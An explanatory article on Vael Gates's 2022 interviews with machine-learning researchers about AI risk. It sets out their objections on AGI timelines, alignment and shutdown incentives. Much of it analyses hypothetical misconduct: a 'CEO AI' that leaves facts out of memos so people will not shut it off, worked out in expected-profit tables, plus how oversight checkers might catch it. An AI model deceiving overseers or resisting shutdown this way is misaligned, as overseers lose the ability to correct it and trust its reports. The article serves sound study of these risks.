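# Machine-learning researchers' objections to AI risk arguments, as recorded by Vael Gates

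## How the objections were collected and classified

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers. Gates asked them what they thought of the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. More than half of those who answered disagreed with some part of the argument, though many of them also agreed with some part. The interviews led to 83 public transcripts, a statistical analysis by Maheen Shermohammed, and a website, opened in early 2023, on which Lukas Trötzmüller and Gates presented the common objections with replies.

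Gates earned a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley in 2021, according to Stanford's *Vael Gates* page, and held the Stanford fellowship the following year. In January 2026 they founded Humans in Control (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and led it until August.

### The argument as the researchers heard it

In a June 2022 talk at Stanford, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, Gates (2022) gave the reasoning in full and described the interviews. The talk cites an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues of authors at the field's two major conferences in 2016. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That figure doesn't explain why most researchers put the danger so low, or what they would say if pressed. In the interviews, Gates pressed researchers on three claims.

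The argument began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gates described loosely as AI able to do all current human jobs, including those of a chief executive or a scientist. Gates pointed to the ten years since 2012, when deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) came to dominate the field, and to GPT-3, a language model that could write text, translate and do some coding and mathematics. If money, talent, algorithms and hardware kept improving, such systems might grow into AGI, or researchers might first need a new approach. Gates asked whether AGI would ever happen, and if so when.

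Gates next raised the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intended. Gates asked people to imagine a "CEO AI" instructed to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Engineers do not know how to turn such wishes into an objective function, the quantity a system is trained to raise or lower, and they might still not know when AGI arrives. Gates asked for comment on the claim that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them ...", and that this is dangerous.

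The last claim concerned instrumental incentives, which are reasons for a system to avoid shutdown or gain resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. In Gates's story, people must approve the CEO AI's big plans, and they ask for a one-page memo on each. If the memo includes certain facts, people shut the system off and it never makes the profit. Leaving those facts out therefore serves its goal, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Gates asked researchers what they made of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure "they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and again that this is dangerous.

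The argument is that a flawed objective becomes alarming when combined with a reason to resist correction. In the talk, Gates showed a boat-racing game in which designers trained a boat to score points, expecting it to win races, but it circled in one corner collecting bonuses. The designers of a game can correct the scoring and try again. A capable system with a reason to resist correction might prevent a second attempt, so on this view people may get only one chance to align it.

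The claims build on one another, so a person who thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to engage with the later ones. In Shermohammed's analysis, such people were less likely to accept either of the later claims. Each of those claims also combines a prediction with a judgement of danger, so a plain "valid" or "invalid" cannot record the view of someone who accepts only one of them. When Gates asked the Stanford audience the shutdown question, one person typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger."

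### The sample and the conversations

Ninety-two of the interviewees had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences in the earlier survey. The other five were experts recommended to Gates.

The 97 interviews fall into two sets. Gates conducted 86 of them between 2 February and 4 March for an academic study overseen by an ethics board. The other 11 belonged to a separate series whose participants agreed beforehand to publication. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), six of these participants were conference authors and five were people, generally more senior, thought "particularly useful to talk to about their opinions about safety". Gates released the 11 transcripts in May 2022 and said the others would stay private, but in July asked the 86 study participants for permission to publish theirs. Eighty-two replied and 72 agreed, so the project's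 web page, *Interviews*, now offers 83 anonymised transcripts.

The group was young and mostly male, with 87 men and a median age of about 30, estimated from graduation dates. It included 38 doctoral students and three full professors. Fifty-seven worked in the United States. About three quarters had heard of "AI safety" in some sense, but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment", so the argument was new to many of them.

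Gates picked the conference authors at random, but recalled that usually fewer than one in twenty replied, and thought this favoured sociable people who had time, or who wanted the payment. The 97 participants are therefore not a random sample, and the percentages below describe them better than they describe the field. The invitation asked only about AI's benefits and risks in general, without mentioning risks from advanced AI, so strong feelings about extinction should have had little effect on who took part.

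Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom and followed a loose script. Gates asked about hopes and worries for AI, then about the world in 50 years or more, then the three core questions, and finally, if time allowed, policy. Gates let people digress. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates talked with a machine-learning researcher at Toronto who later allowed publication under his own name. Duvenaud predicted that within about 50 years most people would be economically marginal, with excellent video games and better drugs. "Oh man. It's not a very exciting future here," Gates replied, and asked for a rating from one to ten. Duvenaud gave no number but called the forecast "pretty optimistic", on the grounds that so many present jobs are terrible. The CEO AI never comes up in the published transcript. Duvenaud had already spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI, and they spent the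 time on other topics.

The flexible interview format brought out reasons that a questionnaire would have missed, but it also meant that the 97 researchers did not all answer the same questions. Gates added some questions late in the series and skipped others when they judged that a person would not be interested. For example, Gates seldom asked people who had rejected the argument whether they would work on alignment, to avoid annoying them. Only 55 people answered that question, and they tended to be more sympathetic to the argument.

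Gates also argued back. They often immediately disputed the claim that people could physically stop a dangerous system, as well as several other objections. Answers from late in a conversation may therefore partly reflect Gates's replies. Gates disclosed their own sympathies to anyone who asked, but at least one interviewee, the anonymous computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), asked what the interview was for only after the last question. Gates then said that they belonged to the AI alignment community.

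Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought the war might have influenced people's sense of how unstable the world was. The interviews also came before the series of new models in April and May 2022 and before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the researchers were judging the prospects of AI from GPT-3 and its contemporaries.

### From transcripts to counts

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of the classifying, with some help and occasional corrections from Gates. Huang read each transcript and attached short labels, called tags, to passages that expressed a recurring view. Huang and Gates made up the tags to fit the themes they found, without basing them on a theory. For the two arguments about risk, some tags recorded whether the person called the argument valid or invalid, and others recorded the reasons for calling it invalid. One person could have several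 tags under a single question, including contradictory ones. Shermohammed then counted how many people had each tag.

This is a workable but rough way to get an overview of at most about 97 hours of conversation. Huang and Gates knew whose words they were tagging and what else the person had said. Gates did not check all of Huang's tags, and Shermohammed calls the process "somewhat haphazard" in the write-up. No second reader tagged the same transcripts independently, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

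The neuroscientist's interview shows how hard the replies could be to classify. Asked about the alignment problem, this person said "I completely agree", but then explained that no society or company could ever settle what the objective should be. Gates was worried instead about writing down an objective that people have already settled on. Asked about shutdown, the neuroscientist said it all depended on the objective function, found it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would tell a robot chief executive to maximise profit, and then granted that simple objectives go badly wrong in large, complex systems. A tagger could reasonably mark that reply as valid, invalid, or both.

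Many answers were counted as both "valid" and "invalid." Ninety-one people answered the question about instrumental incentives. By Shermohammed's count, 55 of them called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 51 called it invalid at some point. That adds up to 106, which is 15 more than the number of people, so 15 must have said both.

Of the 95 people who answered about the alignment problem, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point. Those counts add up to 113, so at least 18 people said both. The true number may be higher, because some people gave answers that fitted neither label, and each such person among the 95 adds one to the overlap.

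Among those who answered, 60% accepted the shutdown argument and 56% rejected it, because some people did both. Forty people only accepted it (44%), 36 only rejected it (40%) and 15 did both (16%). The tags do not show whether those 15 changed their minds under Gates's questioning, considered both sides aloud, or agreed that the incentive exists but doubted that it is dangerous.

The same overlap affects the figures for particular objections. Shermohammed calculated how common each reason was among everyone who had *ever* called an argument invalid, and for instrumental incentives, nearly three in ten of those people had also called it valid. An objection in the data is therefore not necessarily the researcher's final verdict. But when comparing groups of researchers, Shermohammed counted anyone who had ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, however many doubts they also raised, which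 makes agreement look firmer than it was.

### Differences between research fields

By that rule, rejection varied a good deal between research areas. Among researchers in computer vision (the analysis of images), 57% never accepted the alignment argument and 47% never accepted the shutdown argument. In natural language processing, the figures were 58% and 45%. In near-term safety and related areas, such as privacy, fairness and robustness to attack, they were 18% and 29%.

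These groups are small, with about twenty people in computer vision, a dozen in language and 17 in near-term safety, where 18% is three people. Many researchers also counted in more than one field. The labels are uncertain too, because Shermohammed sorted people once by what they told Gates about their work and once by their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the results did not match well. In deep learning, 55% rejected the alignment argument among the roughly ten people labeled by their own descriptions, compared with 35% among the 26 labeled by their profiles.

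The contrast between vision and near-term safety researchers appears under either way of sorting, and is probably real for this sample. Vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety, so unfamiliarity may explain the contrast as much as any technical insight from their field does. People who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), although Shermohammed tested so many pairs of variables that some would look strong by chance.

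### Four familiar objections

Four replies tend to recur in public debate about AI risk: that AGI is far off, that engineers will fix the problems or turn the system off, that humans will stay in control, and that present harms matter more. Huang and Gates instead sorted answers under each interview question, and the table shows which of their tags come closest to each reply.

| Familiar objection | Where it arose in the interviews | Nearest tags, paraphrased |
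|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | When will we get AGI? | It will never happen; it will take 50–200 years; it will take more than 200 years |
| Problems will be fixed, or the system turned off | Alignment problem; instrumental incentives | Normal progress will solve it; testing will catch it; nobody will design the objective function that way; people can physically stop the AI |
| Humans will stay in control | Instrumental incentives | Human oversight, or other AI systems acting as checks and balances |
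| Present harms matter more | Further discussion of both arguments | Misuse is a bigger problem; AGI is less dangerous than other large-scale risks |

The bottom row fits least well. Misuse, meaning harm done by people using AI badly, can be a future risk as easily as a present one, and the other large-scale risks people named included nuclear war, which has nothing to do with present AI. The middle rows overlap, since a person who expects to switch off a faulty system also expects to stay in control of it.

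The table has no row for some common answers. A number of researchers said that humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment need not be perfect. In both replies, the researchers accepted that AI systems will not fully match their designers' intentions, but disputed how much harm would follow. Seven people said they would need to know what type of AGI was coming before they could think about making it safe.

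## AGI is far off, and other problems come first

A researcher can accept that a badly aligned AGI would be dangerous and still see no reason to work on the problem now. More than half of Gates's interviewees thought AGI was over 50 years away or would never come, and some thought other dangers deserved attention first.

### When the researchers expected AGI

Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that AGI would happen, and 72 of them gave some idea of when. The table uses Shermohammed's counts.

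| Answer | People | Share of the 72 who gave a time | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 | 32% | 24% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 29 | 40% | 30% |
| In more than 200 years | 13 | 18% | 13% |
| A very wide range | 20 | 28% | 21% |
| Never, with no date given | 21 | – | 22% |

The shares in the third column add up to 118% because twelve of the 72 people gave more than one answer, for a total of 85 answers. For example, four people gave a wide range and also said 50 to 200 years.

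To compare research fields, Shermohammed counted anyone who had ever given a wide range as "wide range" and everyone else by the soonest date they had named. By this count, 54 of the 97 put AGI more than 50 years off or ruled it out. None of the dozen or so researchers in natural language processing, interviewed nine months before ChatGPT came out, were in the under-50-years group.

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 expected AGI somewhat sooner. According to Gates, the median researcher in that survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within about 45 years. The two results are hard to compare because Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, while Gates let people answer as they liked.

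Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 and two said under 50. Shermohammed and Gates rechecked four of these nine cases and found that each person gave the date after saying "never", so they may have come to think AGI possible during the conversation. "Never" can also mean little more than "not the way things are going".

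### Reasons for doubting AGI

The most common reason interviewees gave for saying AGI would "never" happen was that they could not see current progress leading to it. Others thought progress was too slow, or wanted to see more of it before taking the idea seriously. Some interviewees also knew little about what the newest systems could do. In the June talk, Gates pointed to the new models of April and May 2022. One was Gato, a single neural network from DeepMind that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. As the papers on these models came out, forecasters on the website Metaculus brought their predicted date for a weak form of general AI forward to 2030. Their test included getting a good score on a school mathematics exam and learning an old video game, so a system could pass it and still be far from able to run a company.

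A number of researchers said that deep learning would not lead to AGI and that the field needed a fundamentally new approach. Gates's question had allowed for that, so this objection is about when AGI might arrive and leaves open whether it will. Gates thought the spring's results gave a little more evidence that enlarging deep-learning systems was working, but admitted that the future is very hard to predict.

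Other researchers thought humans were special. They said that machines could not match something in human biology or creativity, or found it weird that people could make something smarter than themselves. Gates replied that evolution made humans, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. This is a good answer both to the claim that AGI is impossible and to the claim that researchers must fully understand the brain first, because evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or understanding of its own.

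The comparison with evolution doesn't show when AGI will arrive, however, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and nobody knows how much of that process engineers can skip. It is also a weaker reply to the people who thought AGI would need a body, perhaps even a robot raised in human-like surroundings, because every intelligence that evolution has produced had a body.

Some respondents said that if the field were on a path to AGI, people would see the danger and stop. In saying so, they accepted most of the argument for risk, and Gates doubted that people are good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it. Others wanted to talk about consciousness, but Gates steered them away from it on the grounds that a system could be dangerous without being conscious.

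Gates conceded that someone worried about AI alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made progress, because they knew nothing of deep learning. Gates also granted that if AGI is 300 years and several paradigms away, people should probably wait until it is closer before worrying much. But Gates saw a case for AGI arriving in 10, 20 or 40 years, and so wanted people working on alignment now.

The timing objection therefore depends on being fairly confident that AGI will arrive late. Someone who gives a wide range of dates cannot rely on it as much, since the range may include early ones. In the interviews, expecting AGI late seems to have lowered people's interest in alignment work more than their opinion of the argument. Among those who answered the question about working on alignment, people who expected AGI in more than 200 years were about as uninterested as those who ruled it out. But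 people who expected AGI in 50 to 200 years were, if anything, more willing than others to accept the shutdown argument, though the numbers are small and noisy.

### The timing objection in late 2026

The most common reason given in 2022, that current progress did not point towards AGI, has held up worst. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) was most of a decade away or more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected it by 2030 and expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (Patel, 2026).

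Patel's reasons include AI's rapid progress in mathematics and other areas where answers can be checked. Patel also cites a November 2026 assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator whose staff had spent three months inside the company. Patel takes METR's findings as evidence that AI is already greatly speeding up AI research.

Such progress is hard to reconcile with the view that machines can't be creative, and it came before anyone had worked out how the brain works. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, four academics, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, argue that many qualities people associate with human thinking are accidents of human evolution that intelligence doesn't require. On their scale, the leading language models already reach the first two levels of general intelligence, which are below a superhuman level. That conclusion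 depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. A model could reach those levels and still be unable to do every human job, which is what Gates had asked about.

Forecasts still differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance that an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress, yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, gave a median of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world, and stressed how uncertain the date is. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is among those with the shortest forecasts. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one-in-three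 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows the work down.

Even the slower of these forecasts are short compared with those in the interviews. Erdil's date of 2040 is 18 years after Gates asked the question, and would have put Erdil among the 23 people who gave a date within 50 years. But these forecasts come from well-known commentators on AI, not from a sample of people who write conference papers, so they do not show how far the field as a whole has moved.

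Many researchers also still doubt deep learning itself. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is close to what Gates heard about the need for a new paradigm. The survey question concerns only one route to AGI, so a person could doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon by another route. The survey also predates the evidence that changed Patel's mind.

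Some doubts remain despite that evidence. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, grants that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told the ICML conference in July that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work, though Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI will come to improve itself. People who thought AGI needs a body can point out that Erdil was still only predicting, for 2027, that AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

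Forecasts that AGI was 50 to 200 years away put its arrival in 2072 at the earliest, so nothing that happened by 2026 could have refuted them. But a researcher who still holds such a forecast needs better grounds for it than the state of AI in early 2022.

### Misuse and other large-scale risks

Seventeen interviewees said that misuse was a bigger problem than misaligned AGI. Eleven said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. These remarks came up in further discussion, where only 29 people had any answer to tag, so more might have agreed if Gates had asked everyone. Gates had begun the interviews by asking what worried people most about AI, and the answers included present harms such as bias, surveillance, manipulation and military uses.

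Gates thought the invasion of Ukraine had influenced the answers about other risks, including nuclear war. But a person who puts nuclear war first may still think AGI deserves a lot of work.

People who put present harms first may mean that these harms are worse, that they are more certain, or that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. Human extinction would be worse than anything AI does now, so present harms can be the worse problem only if extinction is very unlikely. Gates thought even a 5% chance was far too high to gamble on. Present harms are more certain, since biased and intrusive systems already exist and researchers can study them. But people often spend money to guard against disasters that will probably not happen, so certainty alone does not settle what should come first.

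Gates thought that most work on present harms would not help prevent later harms from very advanced systems. Their intuition was that research on robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) might carry over better than work on fairness.

Misuse could also cause a catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat accidents and misuse as one route by which AI might cause human extinction, and AI that pursues goals against human interests as another. They cite Urbina and colleagues (2022), who showed how easily an AI system designed to find medicines could be made to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

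Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument close to what the 17 interviewees said. On this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and malice, which people have reason to curb anyway, so there is little need to study an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that society can work on both, and that finding out which failings matter most may itself require studying takeover scenarios. A defender could count every careless decision by a developer as a human failing, but then the premise would be true of harm from any technology and no longer help anyone choose what to work on.

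### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, surveyed a much larger group in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk, which the team described as a fear of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The team concluded that researchers tend to view AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about its deployment and the harms that result.

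The question asked for a single worry, so the 3% figure does not mean that the other 97% of AI researchers dismiss the risk of extinction. Similarly, 11% named malicious use, but that does not mean the other 89% are unconcerned about it.

The figure also depends on how the survey team sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together these come to 12%, which is an upper limit for worries of this general kind, since one answer could fall into up to three categories and many of these answers may not have been about extinction.

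Researchers look more worried when asked for probabilities in a survey. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and others, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. More than half also thought six other scenarios, including the spread of false information and worsening inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

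O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Those are fair reasons not to rely on the probabilities as forecasts, but the answers are still evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the danger. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already here.

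In the University College London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought it inevitable and 1% of those who did not believe in AGI. Doubts about AGI may therefore explain some of the low priority that researchers gave to extinction. They answered in mid-2024, before the progress that has since shortened some forecasts.

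### Whether talk of extinction distracts

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from popular sources, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

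- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals for laws on future AI.

If the talk has those effects, the argument runs, then it distracts from the real harms of today.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for these premises. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing worry about extinction. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they typically played down the risks. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which a company trying to draw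 attention to those risks would be unlikely to do. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one focused on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, judging by Google searches and the funding of ethics organisations. This is evidence against a large distraction but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because interest in present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The Californian example is not strong evidence either, since legislators still spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

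Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction may occur. For instance, someone worried about present harms might think it urgent to clean biased and toxic material out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might think it useless. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so critics may want to see the same conclusion from people with less of a stake in it.

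One result from the University College London survey also counts a little against the distraction claim. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name privacy as their main worry (5% against 2%), so taking AGI seriously does not seem to have reduced concern about that present harm. The comparison is only suggestive, because a person can believe that AGI is coming without having heard much about extinction.

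## Problems will be fixed, systems can be turned off, and humans will stay in control

Many of the researchers who expected AGI did not think it would be dangerous. Some thought engineers would solve the alignment problem, or enough of it. Others thought people would always be able to correct or stop a system that went wrong.

### Solving alignment along the way

One common objection to the alignment argument was that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of AI development. The tag for this objection covered very mixed responses, so its frequency does not mean that many people made the same argument.

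The best argument for this objection is commercial. Few customers will pay for an assistant that ignores their instructions, so making systems do what people want is part of making them useful. Engineers also learn from each failure.

Gates found this answer confusing. They agreed that people might keep getting better at alignment but doubted that this would produce an AI fully aligned with human values, given who is developing AI and what their goals are. Gates also pointed out that fewer people worked on making advanced AI safe than on making AI more capable, and that the safety community was growing more slowly.

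However, someone can trust normal progress to fix problems without expecting full alignment, so this reply addresses a stronger claim than the objection itself. A better reply is that people may get only one chance. Commercial pressure corrects failures that customers notice and companies can undo. It works much less well when a system conceals a flaw or resists correction, so this objection is only as strong as the objections to the shutdown argument.

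### Testing before release

Some researchers expected companies to test AI as they test cars, toys and drugs, catching problems and adding safeguards before anyone used the system in the real world. Gates said the shutdown question was partly meant to address this view. A system with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to pass the test, whatever it would do afterwards.

Testing an AI just before release is also too late to prevent some harms. Cars mostly endanger people after they leave the factory, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) points out that a powerful AI can cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR recommends that companies test earlier, forecast what a model will be able to do before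 training it, guard and monitor it internally, and tell the public more.

METR still considers testing before release necessary, and a defender of testing could accept the criticism and run the tests earlier. Earlier tests would help with internal use but do little about theft, which calls for better security. They also could not fully cover training, because developers cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

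### Designing the objective properly

Some researchers said that, in the long run, nobody would give a powerful system an objective as crude as the CEO AI's. They made this objection to both arguments, and it was one of the two most common reasons for rejecting the shutdown argument.

Language models have since given this objection some support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses Stuart Russell's story of an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad thinks this would be a serious worry if designers had to write goals as simple formulas, but language models already understand much of what an instruction leaves unsaid. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect people to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

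That exchange is evidence of what the model understands. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do after long training that rewarded it for results, because a system can describe the right action and still take a different one.

Gates did not answer this objection directly in the 2022 talk, but explained that the design problem is hard because human values are difficult to write down, vary between people and cultures, and change over time. Gates favoured systems that are uncertain about their own goals and so have a reason to ask people what they want, and therefore agreed that designers could do better than a crude objective. But Gates thought the research was still at a basic level, and it left open whose answers the AI should follow.

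Even a well-chosen objective may not be enough, because a system can learn a different goal that happens to work during training. Thorstad cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them instead of opening the chests. Thorstad replies that broader training makes such mistakes rarer and that no known example comes close to a catastrophe. Both points are fair, but the experiment still shows that choosing the right objective does not determine what a system will pursue.

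### Whether alignment must be perfect

Gates attributed the danger to very powerful systems that are "not perfectly aligned with human values". Several researchers replied that alignment does not have to be perfect, an objection Gates does not directly answer in the talk.

Thorstad gives the example of an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. It is technically misaligned but not dangerous. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss.

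*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes the related argument that developers do not need to build AI systems that pursue long-term results extremely hard. In such systems, alien motives, and even small flaws in human-like ones, are a problem. The essay grants that this worry has "real force" and is most reassuring about AI of intermediate ability.

This objection weakens Gates's version of the alignment argument more than any other. To show that AGI would be catastrophic, a defender has to show that the remaining errors would be catastrophic, not just that alignment would be imperfect. The objection is less reassuring as a forecast, because nobody knows how close to perfect alignment must be to avoid catastrophe, and companies may well want systems that push hard for long-term results, since that is much of a chief executive's job.

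### Humans are misaligned too

Other researchers pointed out that people also have conflicting goals, and humanity has survived so far. On this view, misaligned AI might be no worse than misaligned people. Gates replied that there are three differences:

- **Power.** Few people can affect millions of others, but AGI might be more powerful than most people.
- **Design.** People are creating these systems, and so have an opportunity to align them.
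- **Similarity.** Humans share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI could have far stranger values.

The most persuasive difference is in power. *AI Survival Stories* notes that peace between countries depends partly on each fearing what the others could do to it. This requires roughly comparable power, and humanity might be unable to deter a vastly stronger AI. It also accepts that countries could cause an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years, so showing that AI is no worse than people would not be very reassuring.

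People design AI, which is a reason to work on alignment but does not make AI more dangerous than humans. Being able to design it may even be grounds for optimism, because parents have far less control over how their children turn out. The point about similarity has become weaker since 2022. Today's language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and Thorstad thinks this makes wildly inhuman goals less likely, though learning to write like a person does not guarantee humanlike goals.

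### The memo, step by step

As an invented example, suppose one of the CEO AI's plans would earn $10 million if people approved it and nothing if the memo led them to shut the system off. The only choice is whether to include one awkward fact in the memo.

| Memo | Chance of approval | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the fact | 20% | $2 million |
| Omits the fact | 90% | $9 million |

A system that maximises expected profit gets no separate reward for staying on. Shutdown matters only because the system earns no profit while it is off, and the same would be true if its goal were to cure patients or plant trees. Gates quoted Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Some researchers objected that AI would never become conscious, but the calculation doesn't require consciousness.

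It does require several other things. The system must be able to plan, in order to compare the results of the two memos. Its goal must persist, so that profit that comes in after people have read the memo still counts. It must have enough information about its situation to work out that people read the memos and can shut it off. It must also give less weight to keeping people informed than to the extra $7 million.

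In 2022, Gates granted that no current system showed such incentives, and suggested this was because AI was not yet good enough at reasoning or at working in complex settings. If so, the lack of examples is weak evidence about more capable systems. But the lack of examples also meant that the researchers had to judge the shutdown argument on its reasoning alone.

### Penalties, off switches and oversight

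Researchers who said the loss function would not create an incentive to avoid shutdown could propose a penalty for misleading people. In the memo example, any penalty worth more than $7 million would be enough. But a one-page memo has to omit almost everything, so designers would need to specify which omissions count as misleading. The system would then need to learn that exact aim rather than a similar one. This is still an alignment problem, though a narrower and perhaps easier one.

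Other researchers said that people could physically stop the machine. Gates replied that a system that reasons as well as a person may foresee the attempt and act to prevent it. An off switch is therefore not guaranteed to work, but the system's resistance might also fail, since plenty of prisoners are as clever as their guards and stay in prison. The outcome would depend on how much more capable the system was than the people trying to stop it and how much access they had already given it.

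A few researchers suggested not telling the AI that people could shut it down. Gates thought that a system operating in the real world would work this out. This is convincing for the CEO AI, because running a company requires knowing that machines can be switched off. A system with a very narrow job might not find out, but the dispute was not about such systems.

The other leading reason researchers gave for rejecting the shutdown argument was that people, or other AI systems acting as checks and balances, would oversee the AI. Gates was sympathetic and thought some form of oversight was key, but doubted that having a person watch an AI's decisions would be enough if the AI could outthink that person.

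Judging by the memo figures, oversight could do a lot without being perfect. Suppose a second AI compares every memo with the company's records, and people shut the CEO AI off whenever the checker finds an important omission. Leaving the fact out still earns $9 million on average if the checker misses the omission, but nothing if the checker catches it. If the checker catches more than about 78% of omissions, even a system designed only to maximize profit does better by being honest.

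It is difficult to keep the catch rate that high as systems improve. A checker much weaker than the CEO AI will miss more, and an equally capable one may have flaws of its own. Gates's reply therefore shows why oversight is likely to get harder, but not that it must fail.

### From useful power to catastrophe

The memo example gives an AI a reason to mislead people about one plan. In the talk, Gates went much further and described people as possible obstacles to an AI's goals, which it might harm without malice, as people step on ants. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments do not reach that conclusion, because they run together three claims:

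1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

The first claim can be true even if the others are false. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because of other values such as fairness and the welfare of others. Likewise, an AI could find power useful and still refuse to do what is needed to get it.

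Several researchers have tried to supply the missing step with mathematics. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with its own reward, and being switched off is a state it can never leave. Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. In a simple case, an agent can go to the "off" state or to any of nine others, and must stay there. If the ten rewards are all different, "off" has the highest reward in only one shuffle in ten. More generally, Turner and colleagues proved that keeping more options open tends to be best under most shuffles. They conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

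Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favour entering it. So either designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or a clever AI would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off. In the second case, counting states is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

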